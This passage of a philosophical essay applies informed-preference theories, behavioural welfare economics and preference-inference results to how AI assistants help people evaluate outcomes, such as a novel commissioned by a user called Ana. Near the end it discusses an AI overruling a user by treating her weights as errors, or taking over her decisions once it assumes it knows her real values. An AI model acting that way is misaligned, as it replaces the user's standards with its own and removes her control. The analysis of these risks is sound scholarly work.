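Sobel's 1994 article *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* concerns whole lives, because many of these theories have the informed self compare every life that a person could lead. In a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author list four objections that he raises, and explain that two of them build on a pair of claims. Some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them, and experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Together with Rosati's version, the argument runs roughly as follows:

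1. To compare two options, the informed self must know what each is like to live.
2. For some options, only living them gives that knowledge.
3. What such an option is like depends on the character and history of the person living it.
4. Some options call for characters or histories that nobody can have at the same time.
5. So there is no single standpoint from which a person can fully appreciate, and compare, all of their options.

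Sobel's example is a person's possible first kisses. As Sobel later restated it, someone who had tried many of them could not experience the next one the way a person who had never kissed anybody would.

Suppose Tom could have his first kiss at a party when he is fifteen, or at nineteen with someone he loves. If his informed self tries the party kiss first, he already knows what kissing is like when he gets to the later one, and he cannot help comparing them. If he reverses the order, the same thing happens with the party kiss. He can experience only one of the possible kisses as a first kiss, however many there are. More information will not help, because learning what one kiss is like prevents him from finding out what the others would have been like as first kisses.

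Rosati's version depends on character as well as history. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, describes a person who freely points out friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts the friends, an advisor has to empathize with them. But the advisor may also have to compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness, and normally only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easier, because your tastes afterward will be the same whichever you eat. To fully appreciate both lives, an advisor would have to change character so easily that they would have no personality of their own on which to base a preference.

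Norlin thinks Rosati shows that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to difficult problems, but not that such an advisor is impossible. He also notes that the argument counts only against theories that require a person to know everything about their options. A theory that required only what the person is capable of knowing might avoid it. Sobel wrote in 2009 that informed-desire theories were still the most plausible account of well-being available, despite the objections he had raised.

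Norlin's weaker standard suits AI-assisted evaluation better, since no real user knows everything. But it does not entirely avoid the problem. Tom can know what either first kiss is like, but not both, so what he would want after learning all he can may depend on which one he comes to know.

### Reports, sequences and amnesia

The simplest fix is to use reports in place of experience. Tom could ask friends about their first kisses, and someone who has read many fantasy novels can learn a lot from a review of another one. Reports work well when the listener has had similar experiences and can use them to fill in what the words leave out. In *The Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul argues that people sometimes need to have an experience before they can imagine certain things well enough to grasp them. Paul sets aside the dispute over whether experience also teaches extra facts. On this view,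 some listeners could not imagine what a report described even if it contained every fact.

A theorist could stipulate a better imagination, as Railton does when he gives A+ unlimited imaginative powers. This deals with Tom's inexperience, but it doesn't answer Rosati's question of how someone can imagine an obtuse life exactly as the obtuse person lives it while also feeling the sympathy that person lacks.

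Another repair is to let the informed self live through the options one after another and remember them all. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, objects that memories of earlier lives would change how later ones feel. Suppose that President Kennedy is assassinated in 1963 in all of a person's possible lives. The news would shock the informed self only in the first life, because in every later one the informed self would expect it, and so would not feel what the person actually living that life would feel.

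Amnesia might solve this if the informed self forgets everything before starting each life and recovers all the memories at the end. Tom could then experience every first kiss as his first. Sobel objects that suddenly recalling a life, from an outlook shaped by many other lives, may be very different from living it. If Tom remembers a thousand first kisses, he may find each of them slightly ridiculous, and his judgment of the party may then reflect the other kisses more than the party itself.

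Sobel also suggests that the procedure might drive the informed self insane. The obvious response is to require a sane advisor, but perhaps anybody similar enough to the original person would go mad, leaving no suitable advisor. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* complains that such arguments treat an ideal advisor too much like a human being. The complaint is fair if the advisor is only a computation, but it is weaker for a theory of one person's good, whose advisor is supposed to be an improved version of that person.

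Campbell defends amnesia for the narrower purpose of ranking lives by how satisfying they feel to the person living them. His informed self can enter each life as often as it likes, always without remembering the others, and then compares the lives in pairs. The more satisfying life gets two points and the other gets none, or each gets one if they are too close to call. The points are needed because life X may be too close to Y to call, and Y too close to Z, even though X is clearly more satisfying than Z. In that case X scores three, Y two and Z one.

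Campbell concedes that nobody could fully appreciate, at the same moment, a sadist's delight in causing suffering and a philanthropist's delight in relieving it, but replies that people can say whether they prefer chocolate or strawberry ice cream even though nobody can fully taste both at once. This is a good reply for satisfaction, because on Campbell's view how satisfying a life feels is a fact about that life. The informed self only has to report that fact, so different informed selves should agree.

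The same reply doesn't settle which life the person should want. Campbell admits that someone's most satisfying life might be that of a serial killer, and hopes that most people would not want that life even if they knew this. With amnesia, the informed self might therefore learn how each life feels, but it would still need a character and values of its own to choose between them, and Rosati suspects it would lack these.

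The LessWrong post proposes a fix that doesn't rely on a single judge. It concerns coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should be guided by what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown in other ways we would welcome. crazy88 and the co-author apply a model inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to one person at a time. An AI would simulate many versions of the person, each of whom had developed differently, and appoint some of them to a parliament where they would vote and trade votes. No member would have to forget anything, because each would have lived only one life.

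The parliament still has no member who can compare all the lives, so each may overvalue or undervalue parts of their own. Choosing members at random could also be a mistake if most of the possible lives would drive the person insane. The post argues that these flaws might rule out the parliament as a definition of what is good for someone, but that an AI may be able to tolerate the flaws if it is only trying to find out roughly what is good for that person. That seems right, and it applies to evaluation too. Ana's twenty test readers are a little like a parliament. Each can tell her what it was like to read the novel for the first time, which she could never experience herself, but she has to decide how much each reaction counts.

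### When vivid information distorts

These repairs assume that people become better judges of an option when they experience it more fully. Allan Gibbard challenges this assumption in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), arguing that vividly realizing a truth can sometimes lead a person astray. Someone who vividly pictured what was happening inside their fellow diners' bodies might no longer want to eat in company. Even if the picture were accurate, we would not conclude that dining with friends had been a mistake.

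Addiction is a more extreme case. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a writer called Eliezer imagines being a heroin addict who thinks heroin is a wonderful idea. The addict knows firsthand what the drug is like, but Eliezer does not want an AI to treat the craving as a reason to supply it. Eliezer proposes that an AI should instead model how a person would use their current values to judge the future experience, including the new desires that come with it. Sidgwick relied on present wants for much the same reason.

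If the comment is right, the first step in the argument against full-information theories is too strong. The informed self doesn't always have to live a life to judge it, and may be a worse judge after living it. But this also weakens the theories, because their defenders can no longer assume that someone who has tried both options is the better judge. They would have to distinguish experiences that inform someone from those that merely sway them.

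An AI assistant faces this problem whenever it chooses how to present a consequence. The recording of a child crying over the villain's first scene accurately conveys one child's reaction, but nineteen other children may have loved the scene silently. Sobel could object that the recording gives Ana an inaccurate picture of the book. The assistant could correct that picture by letting her hear from the other children at similar length.

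Gibbard's diner is harder to help, because the picture contains no mistake to correct. Brandt's requirement that people face the facts repeatedly may help if the disgust wears off, but the disgust might also get worse. Perhaps the best an assistant can do is present the same consequence both plainly and vividly, and record whether the verdict changes. If it does, a developer learns that the verdict depends on vividness, but not which verdict to trust.

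### Two films of the future

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the AI researcher Stuart Russell uses a similar idealization to explain what he means by a person's preferences. He supposes that you could watch two films, each showing a future life you might lead in enough detail and breadth to serve as a virtual experience. You could then say which life you preferred, or that you had no preference. Russell wants machines to learn preferences of this kind, which cover everything a person might care about.

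The films have to convey what each life is like from the inside. An ordinary film of Tom's party would show a nervous fifteen-year-old but would not make the viewer nervous in the same way. If the films are immersive enough to convey this, the earlier problems return. The viewer watches the second film after the first has affected them, and a viewer who forgets the first film between screenings still has to remember both to choose. A vivid enough film could also have the effect Gibbard describes.

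Russell's films are a thought experiment describing what a machine should try to estimate, and he wants the machine to remain uncertain about its estimate. This may be good enough for many pairs of futures. Almost anybody would prefer a film in which they recover from an illness to an otherwise identical one in which they do not, whichever they watched first. But if the order of the films would change the person's answer, the thought experiment does not pick out a single preference for the machine to learn or be uncertain about.

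### Choices that change the chooser

Real people do not live through all their options, and some of their choices have outcomes they cannot imagine. Paul calls some of these choices transformative. Paul (2019) explains in *Reply to Symposiasts* that people ordinarily look within themselves to predict how they will respond to an experience. They cannot do this accurately for a transformative experience, so the model they would use to make the decision lacks the value of that experience.

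The standard example is becoming a parent. According to Paul, only having a child teaches you what it is like to be a parent. Having a child may also change what you value, so that someone who used to love parties comes to prefer game nights at home. When you ask beforehand whether you would be glad to have had a child, you do not know what being a parent will be like or what you will care about by then.

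Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that an AI assistant cannot close this gap, even though it could learn from the experience of millions of parents. The argument does not depend on the faults of current systems, because Villiger assumes throughout that AI draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist.

One difficulty is that people's reports of what an outcome is worth are hard to interpret. Rational choice theory represents the value of an outcome by a utility, and the zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If a function u represents a person's preferences, then so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b. You therefore can't use a parent's report that having children is worth 80 until you know how to convert it to your own scale.

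To convert the parent's 80 to your scale, you would need two outcomes whose value you know on both scales. Suppose one outcome is worth 20 to the parent and 0 to you, and another is worth 60 to the parent and 10 to you. Your value is then a quarter of the parent's, minus 5, so the parent's 80 becomes 15 on your scale. Villiger doubts that anyone has two such fixed points. Verbal ratings such as "rather liked" are easier to collect, but people may understand the words differently, and how much someone likes an outcome is only part of its value.

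An assistant could instead use the person's own data. Bioethicists have proposed a predictor that would use an unconscious patient's emails, blog posts and social media posts, together with data about other people, to estimate what the patient would choose. Villiger considers using it for the decision to have a child. Your data might show that you watch many videos of babies, but that can't predict your choice without a generalization, such as "people who watch more of these videos value parenthood more." If the generalization comes from other people, the prediction reflects the values of people like you. A generalization drawn only from your own past choices would be based on choices that weren't about having a child.

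Villiger also discusses a digital twin, a language model trained further on your personal data. In theory, the twin could go through simulated parenthood, and you could then talk to it to get to know the person you might become. Villiger points out that the twin would be imitating your future self and would never have had a child. A real parent who used to be much like you might be at least as helpful.

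Predictions may still be useful despite these objections. Something a person cannot imagine may still be predictable, and Villiger allows, for the sake of argument, that the predictions might be accurate. Someone deciding whether to have a child could sensibly consider what happened to a thousand similar people, even if the resulting statistic did not seem to describe them. Villiger's last point is harder to answer. Even if the assistant correctly predicts both how parenthood will feel and how it will change your values, you still have to decide how much weight to give your current values relative to your later ones, and data about parents cannot settle that.

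Villiger treats difficult choices differently when the options are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls "on a par". Suppose you are choosing between becoming a physician, to help others, and becoming a philosopher, to pursue truth. You may understand both well enough and find neither better, yet not regard them as equal, because you wouldn't be happy to decide by tossing a coin. Chang holds that a person can then commit to one option, and that committing creates a new reason in its favor. You might decide to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being, and become a physician for that reason.

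Villiger thinks AI can help here. A conversation with a language model may prompt you to think of such a reason, or you may find one in its text and adopt it. Either way, it counts only if you recognize it as a reason and make it yours, so simply doing what the model recommends would not be enough.

This help creates a problem for AI training that accurate information cannot solve. If tennis and soccer are on a par for you and you commit to tennis, you will choose tennis next time too. Villiger notes that you will then behave just like someone who preferred tennis all along. Developers who train a reward model on verdicts that users reach with AI help could likewise mistake a new commitment for an old preference.

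### When a summary is enough

Most work people give to AI systems is not transformative, and users often don't need to experience the result to judge it. Someone who wants software to delete duplicate photos needs to know which photos are gone, and would learn nothing more by watching it run. In these cases, a good summary can contain everything the user needs to judge the result.

Ana's novel is partly like this. From an accurate two-page summary, she can tell whether the plot holds together, whether the heroine survives, and roughly how much violence there is. If she has read many similar books, she can also imagine much of what the summary leaves out.

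Ana has less basis for judging whether the book is hopeful. In the summary, the heroine loses her home, finds two friends and sets out again. That could describe a hopeful book or a bleak one, depending on the dialogue, the pace and what the narrator dwells on. If the assistant adds that the ending is uplifting and Ana has nothing else to judge by, she can only repeat its opinion, as Jain and colleagues' raters tended to do. She asked for a book that reads as hopeful, so she should read some of it before judging whether it does.

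Ana may not need to read the whole book. The assistant could give her the last chapter and a few passages chosen at random, so that it doesn't pick only the most cheerful ones. It should do this before giving her the summary. If the summary reveals that the heroine's kindly guide is the villain, the twist can no longer surprise Ana, just as Tom could not have his first kiss again, and what would delight a new reader might seem clumsy to her. However much she reads, she cannot read the book as a twelve-year-old does, so she still needs the test readers for that.

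Developers could test where summaries are good enough. They could ask some users to judge a finished work from a summary, then read it in full and answer the same questions again, to see which answers change. Because the summary may affect how users read the work, other users should read the work first. If answers about the plot stay the same while answers about the tone change, the summary can replace the full work for questions about the plot. This would require far less reading than having every user read everything.

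The experiment works less well when the outcome changes the user. Suppose Nadia and Omar ask an agent to plan their family's permanent move to a remote island. They want a house near a school, a job for each of them and a total cost below their savings. They can check all of this from a summary before they leave, but they cannot check what island life will be like for them. Waiting does not fully solve the problem, because Liang and colleagues' hindsight ratings work only if the user's preferences stay the same. After five years, Nadia and Omar may love the quiet because living there has changed their tastes, or hate it because they have become lonelier.

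A developer can still ask the couple whether the plan gave them the house, the jobs and the budget they requested, and rely on the answer. It is also worth asking whether they are glad they moved, for their sake and the next family's. But they will answer that question after five years of living on an island, which they had never done when they made the request.

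## Correcting errors in the evaluator's reasoning

People can have all the facts and experience they need and still reason badly from them. Ana might score two drafts of her novel for plot, style and tone, add up the scores wrongly, and choose the draft she likes less. An assistant could redo the sum without changing her standards. Most informed-preference theories, including those of Rawls and Harsanyi, would require correcting such errors.

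In report (d), the assistant tells Ana that she has given the first chapter too much weight in her opinion of the book. Unlike a sum, the weight of a first chapter may not have a right answer, so somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake before an assistant can correct it. Behavioral economists, who study how people's actual choices differ from those of an ideally rational person, have argued at length about how to decide this.

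### Preference purification

Economists have traditionally judged policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, which they infer from people's choices. That works only if the choices are consistent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe experiments in which people's choices were inconsistent. In one, students put a price on a coffee mug. The median was $3.12 among students choosing between the mug and money, but $7.12 among students who already had the mug and could sell it back. Both groups had the same options, to leave with the mug or with money. In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry, than if they chose after lunch.

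Many behavioral economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes. They try to work out what the person would have chosen without the mistake and judge policies by that. Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call this preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized "nudges", describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Their standard closely resembles a full-information theory.

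Purification can be a mechanical procedure. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments. The answers conflict with expected utility theory, which values a gamble by averaging the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. One proposal is to estimate how far the patient's answers distort probabilities and exaggerate losses, then recalculate the choice without those distortions. In another model, each shopper has a true weight for every product feature, and makes a mistake when they give a feature extra weight because it stands out. An assistant built on that model could tell Ana that a striking first chapter had distorted her weights, and offer to restore the true ones.

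Purification is sometimes fairly uncontroversial. Energy suppliers may sell the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest when the tariffs are complicated. Infante and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to call this a mistake, because people prefer to pay less for the same thing and anyone can calculate which tariff costs least. Nobody can calculate the right price for a mug this way. Even if the two prices can't both be right, the experiment does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

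### The inner rational agent

An economist can't decide which price is the mistake without knowing what the student really thinks the mug is worth. Infante and colleagues argue that purification therefore assumes an "inner rational agent", whose complete and consistent preferences it tries to recover. This agent lives inside a psychological shell, which interferes by giving it poor information, causing miscalculations, and failing to carry out its decisions.

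Infante and colleagues object that psychology gives no reason to expect such an inner agent. Consistent choices need a psychological explanation just as much as inconsistent ones do, but purifiers explain only the inconsistent ones. Purifiers might reply that the inner agent is the slow, reflective kind of thinking that some psychologists call System 2. Infante and colleagues answer that reflective thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and probably supports it, so it may be unable to produce a full set of preferences on its own.

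Infante and colleagues also offer a thought experiment about a cafeteria. Joe picks cream cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on the counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose that sound reasoning doesn't settle which is better. SuperReasoner still has Joe's feelings, so he is inclined to take whichever is more prominent, and they believe that doing so would break no principle of sound reasoning. In that case, removing every mistake from Joe's reasoning would leave his choice as dependent on the display as before.

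SuperReasoner might have to invent a preference between cake and fruit if a purifier insists that a truly rational person must have a fixed one. We would learn nothing from an invented preference about what Joe already wanted.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a hidden preference always exists for purification to find. It still allows correction where reasoning does settle the matter, since SuperReasoner would presumably never pay extra for identical electricity. It also allows a more modest practice that Infante and colleagues call regularization. Because somebody has to choose a treatment, the doctor may adjust the patient's answers to fit a consistent theory, as long as the doctor does not claim to have discovered the patient's hidden preferences. Training a reward model arguably does something similar when it fits one scoring rule to many inconsistent verdicts, and that rule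 may be useful even if no user ever had it in mind.

### Mistakes without hidden preferences

Defenders of behavioral welfare economics reply that they can identify mistakes without assuming an inner rational agent. The economist Douglas Bernheim (2016) agrees with much of the criticism and doubts that "true preferences" exist in people's heads. He thinks people weigh the many aspects of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that the weights may depend on what stands out at the time.

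Bernheim distinguishes direct judgments, which concern ends, from indirect judgments, which concern means. Suppose Norma must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both, but she takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. If she would have taken the red box after another look, her choice meets both of Bernheim's conditions for a mistake: she misunderstood her options in a way that conflicts with the information available to her, and she would choose differently without the misunderstanding. If she prefers pears to apples anyway, she misunderstood her options but still made the right choice.

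The same test applies to an American visitor in London who looks left and steps in front of a bus coming from the right. A bystander can pull the visitor back without a theory of the visitor's true preferences. Bernheim's definition also avoids the circular reasoning in which economists identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences, but infer those preferences from choices that are not mistaken.

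Bernheim is much less willing to correct direct judgments. He says economic research has never shown that anyone likes a thing "too much". If Norma knows exactly what apples and pears are like and prefers apples, an analyst who would weigh their qualities differently merely disagrees with her.

If people's choices still conflict once they understand their options, Bernheim would leave the conflict unresolved. If someone understands a question each time it is asked but values an object at anything from $3 to $5 depending on the wording, Bernheim concludes that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to them. He counts one option as clearly better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

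This answers much of the objection about the inner agent, because Joe can keep his inconsistent choices between cake and fruit. Other defenders also think purification, or something close to it, can survive. Thoma (2021) argues that the framework Bernheim developed with Antonio Rangel withstands Sugden's criticism once economists rethink its normative foundations. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can require purified preferences to fit together without supposing that a flawless reasoner inside the person produced them. But there is usually more than one way to make a set of preferences coherent, so coherence alone would not show the students which price to change.

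Bernheim's approach also has drawbacks. It often gives no answer, and it depends on being able to tell misunderstandings from values. He shows how hard that can be with two fictional economists, Norman and Norma, who use the same model to predict the same choices but disagree about which choices are good for people. In the model, every option has two numbers, s and u, and people choose the option with the highest s among those whose u is high enough. Norman thinks that u measures how good an option is and s measures how noticeable it is, so he thinks people choose the most noticeable option that is good enough. Norma thinks the reverse, so in her view people choose the best option that they notice.

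### What behavior alone cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is very general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which represents how the person turns values into actions, biases included. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy π, which lists what they would do in every situation:

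p(R) = π

An observer who wants to know a person's reward function R can see only what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer knows the person's policy π perfectly, so more data would not help. Even then, R could be any reward function, because for each one there is at least one planner that turns it into π, namely the planner that ignores its input and always produces π.

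Scientists often deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the person's behavior can be:

- The person values nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what π prescribes, and always succeeds.
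- The person values doing anything except what π prescribes, and always picks the worst action available.

The proof relies on any explanation that fits the behavior already containing π, since applying p to R produces it. So no such explanation can be much shorter than a description of π. Each absurd explanation needs only that description and a few extra lines of code, at least in any reasonable programming language. A sensible explanation also has to record how strongly each bias affects the person, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but don't prove it.

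Their result about opposites does not depend on that claim. Take a sensible explanation (p, R) and reverse both parts. The new reward function is −R, so the person hates everything they seemed to value. The new planner, −p, treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. The two reversals cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed explanation fits the behavior perfectly and is only slightly longer, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposites.

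In one of their less strange examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand, and Bob can beat it only with two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand.

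In real life, we could learn more by watching Alice when she knew what Bob held. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we would be relying on many "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behavior. People often agree about one another's goals and errors, so they must share some of these assumptions, and the theorem shows that they can't have learned them from behavior alone.

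The theorem also covers Ana's marks, because giving a mark is a behavior. If she tells her assistant that she was wrong to like the first chapter so much, the assistant has to interpret that behavior too. She may have noticed an error, or she may have adopted the assistant's view of first chapters. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order.

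### Two drafts and three explanations

A small calculation shows how this could affect training. Suppose the agent writes two drafts of Ana's novel, and she has read the first chapter of each. She rates each draft out of ten for the quality of its prose and for how hopeful it is, then combines the ratings:

Score = (weight on prose × prose) + (weight on hope × hope)

Before the assistant speaks, both weights are 0.5. Ana believes that draft A has 8 for prose and 4 for hope, and that draft B has 3 for prose and 7 for hope. Draft A therefore scores 6 and draft B scores 5. After the assistant speaks, draft A scores 5 and draft B scores 6, so her preference reverses.

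New beliefs would explain this. If Ana has learned that draft A has only 2 for hope and draft B has 9, her old weights give:

- Draft A: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5
- Draft B: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 6

New weights would explain it equally well. If she still believes what she believed before, but now puts 0.25 on prose and 0.75 on hope, the scores are:

- Draft A: 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5
- Draft B: 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 7 = 6

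A developer who sees only Ana's marks cannot tell whether the assistant informed her about the drafts or made her care more about hope. The two explanations lead to different recommendations. Suppose a third draft has 9 for prose and 3 for hope, and everyone, including Ana, knows this. It scores 6 with her old weights, as high as any draft she has seen, but 4.5 with her new ones, below both other drafts.

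Asking Ana to mark the third draft would therefore distinguish between these two explanations, provided that she uses the same weights for every draft and cares only about prose and hope. But it would not show whether a change in her weights was a correction. Perhaps hope always mattered three times as much to her as prose, and two polished first chapters temporarily distracted her. The assistant would then have corrected a mistake in her reasoning, and she would give the third draft 4.5, the same mark as if the assistant had talked her into new values.

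A developer could try to separate these explanations by also asking Ana about the third draft before the assistant speaks. She would see the draft's two ratings but none of its text, so its first chapter could not distract her.

| Explanation | Third draft before help | Third draft after help |
|---|---|---|
| She learned new facts about drafts A and B | 6 | 6 |
| She adopted new weights | 6 | 4.5 |
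| She stopped making a slip in her weighting | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The test makes the normative assumption that Ana's real weights show when she judges from ratings alone. Someone could argue the opposite, that she can't tell what good prose is like from a bare 9, so she can give prose its proper weight only after reading some. Her marks can't establish which setting distorts her judgment, but it is still worth looking for an undistorted one. Bernheim imagines an economist who claims that Norman really prefers salad but never orders it because habit always stops him. If no setting would lead Norman to choose salad, Bernheim would not accept that he prefers it. Likewise, an assistant that claims Ana's real weights are 0.25 and 0.75 should be able to describe a setting in which she would use them without being told to.

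### Modeling what the evaluator believes

Developers can also distinguish new beliefs from new weights by finding out what the evaluator believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) begins with an experiment in which an AI had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they approved of the wrong behavior. If developers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have treated the approval as approval of grasping and trained the AI to grasp.

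Lang and Forré turn this idea into a method of calculation. They describe an outcome by its features, such as how scary a story is, and assume that the evaluator attaches a fixed value to each feature. The evaluator's feedback adds up these values according to the features they believe are present:

Feedback = sum over features of (believed strength × value)

The outcome's real worth to the evaluator uses the same values with the actual strengths:

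Worth = sum over features of (actual strength × value)

If developers know the feedback and the beliefs behind it, they can often solve the first equation for the values and substitute those into the second. In one example, a child called Alice gives scores of −3, 1, 0 and 4 to four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Given what she believes is in each story, only one set of values fits her scores: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons.

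The method works for Ana too. Suppose that, after the assistant has spoken, she also tells the developer how she now rates each draft for prose and hope. If her ratings are 8 and 2 for draft A, and 3 and 9 for draft B, the weights have to satisfy:

- 8 × (weight on prose) + 2 × (weight on hope) = 5
- 3 × (weight on prose) + 9 × (weight on hope) = 6

The only solution is 0.5 for each, so her weights have not changed. If she repeats her original ratings, the only solution is weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Her weights could not be worked out from her marks alone, but they can be once she has answered two questions about each draft.

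But the developer needs to know her beliefs, and many models of them can fit the same feedback. Lang and Forré mention a trivial one with a single feature, "goodness", which fits any feedback and explains nothing. They acknowledge that developers can't expect to describe an evaluator's beliefs exactly. A rougher model will do if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the exact model can, and if the feedback then leaves only one possible answer. They suggest building such models from large AI models, but call the idea preliminary.

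Knowing the evaluator's beliefs may still not be enough if the evaluator never notices an important feature. In another of their examples, a person judges blocks of computer code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Because the person never knowingly judges a flaw, their feedback is compatible with a scoring rule that rewards flaws. Adding a block whose flaw they do notice solves the problem. Similarly, if Ana overlooks every frightening passage, we cannot calculate from her marks what she thinks of fear.

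Changes in the beliefs Ana reports can also be ambiguous. When she lowers draft A's rating for hope from 4 to 2, she may have learned that the ending is bleak or changed her idea of what counts as hopeful. Bernheim raises the same problem for happiness surveys, whose scales have no units. People who have had colostomies report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse the operation. He suspects that they have changed how they use the scale. Asking Ana what happens in the ending would be safer than asking for a number.

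Lang and Forré's equations also rest on a normative assumption about where errors occur. The evaluator's beliefs about features can be wrong, but whatever weights best explain the feedback count as the evaluator's values. Bernheim draws roughly the same line between misunderstandings and direct judgments. This line is sensible because a developer can check beliefs against the book. But if developers adopt it, an assistant can never literally be right that Ana "overweighted" something she understood correctly.

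### "You overweighted the first chapter"

Report (d) may still correct Ana by her own standards if it is about her beliefs. She has read only one chapter, so she must be using it to estimate what the others are like. Suppose the first chapter is elegant and the rest are clumsy. The assistant then corrects a false belief about the book when it tells her that she relied too heavily on the opening, just as another look inside the boxes would correct Norma's. It would do better to show her some later pages and leave out the word "overweighted", so that she could decide for herself how much to lower her mark.

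The assistant may also be pointing out that Ana has broken her own rule. Perhaps she wrote in her order that the ending mattered most to her, but her mark for the book depends almost entirely on its opening. She would probably want to know this, but the conflict does not show whether she should change the mark or give up the rule.

Infante and colleagues discuss a famous example, the statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern expected utility theory and then discovered that his own choices broke its rules. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble that offered a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. When he redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred lottery tickets, he saw that both choices depended on whether he would trade a sure $500,000 for ten chances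 in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He decided that he would not, reversed his second choice, and felt that he had "corrected an error".

Savage learned from the theory that his two choices were inconsistent, but he had to consult his own taste to decide which one to reverse. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, though they doubt that his was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Likewise, Ana's assistant can show her that her mark conflicts with her rule, and perhaps describe the book in a way that makes the conflict easier to see. If it tells her to change the mark rather than the rule, it is making her choice for her.

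In the remaining cases, Ana has no false belief and has broken no rule. She may know that the later chapters are weaker and still care most about the first, because she expects twelve-year-olds to give up on books that start slowly, or because she loves a good opening. If the assistant tells her that she has given the chapter too much weight, "too much" can only mean more than someone else would give it, such as a critic, an average reader or the assistant itself. Following the advice would replace her standard with theirs. The assistant could properly question her prediction about twelve-year-olds, which may be false, but not her love of good openings.

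Ana's agreement would not prove that the assistant had corrected her, since raters often adopt an AI's judgment when they see it. A developer could require the assistant to support any claim about her weights by citing a false belief she holds or a rule she stated before it spoke. Armstrong and Mindermann give a reason to be strict about this. If an AI system assumes it knows a person's real values and that the person pursues them badly, it will expect to do better by taking over the person's decisions. An assistant that could classify any of Ana's weights as errors could justify overruling her in the same way.

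Sometimes Ana will have no settled weights for the assistant to respect. She may prefer whichever draft's opening she read last, just as Joe takes whatever is at the front of the counter. The assistant can truthfully tell her that her preference depends on the reading order, without claiming that either preference is a mistake.

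## When reflection changes what the evaluator wants

Suppose Ana has all the facts she needs about her novel, has read enough of it to know its tone, and has weighed its parts correctly. She still wants a hopeful book. In report (e), her assistant challenges that wish itself, arguing that hopeful endings are dishonest because they promise children a world they will not find.

This is the most ambitious kind of help because it may change what Ana wants for its own sake. That is not obviously illegitimate, since people do change such wants after thinking hard about them, and they sometimes describe the change as having learned something. But careful people who start with the same wants can finish with different ones, so a developer needs to know whether Ana's new mark shows what she would want after thinking the matter through or only which argument she happened to hear.

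### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known description of such reflection comes from Rawls. A person starts with general principles and judgments about particular cases, and notices that they conflict. They adjust a principle or a judgment, check the result against everything else they believe, and continue until it all fits together. Rawls called this end state reflective equilibrium. Any principle or judgment can be revised, so a person may give up a principle because of a firm judgment about one case, or give up the judgment to keep the principle.

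Ana might find that she believes three things:

1. There is nothing wrong with giving a twelve-year-old a hopeful book.
2. It is wrong to tell children things that are not true.
3. A hopeful ending tells children that their own lives will turn out well, which for some of them is not true.

She cannot keep all three, but she can restore consistency by giving up any one of them.

| Claim she gives up | What might lead her to do so | Book she then wants |
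|---|---|---|
| Hopeful books are fine | The assistant's argument | A bleaker one than she ordered |
| Never tell children anything untrue | She remembers being glad that her parents said everything would be all right | The hopeful book she ordered |
| A hopeful ending makes a promise | She decides that a story about one heroine predicts nothing about its readers | The hopeful book she ordered |

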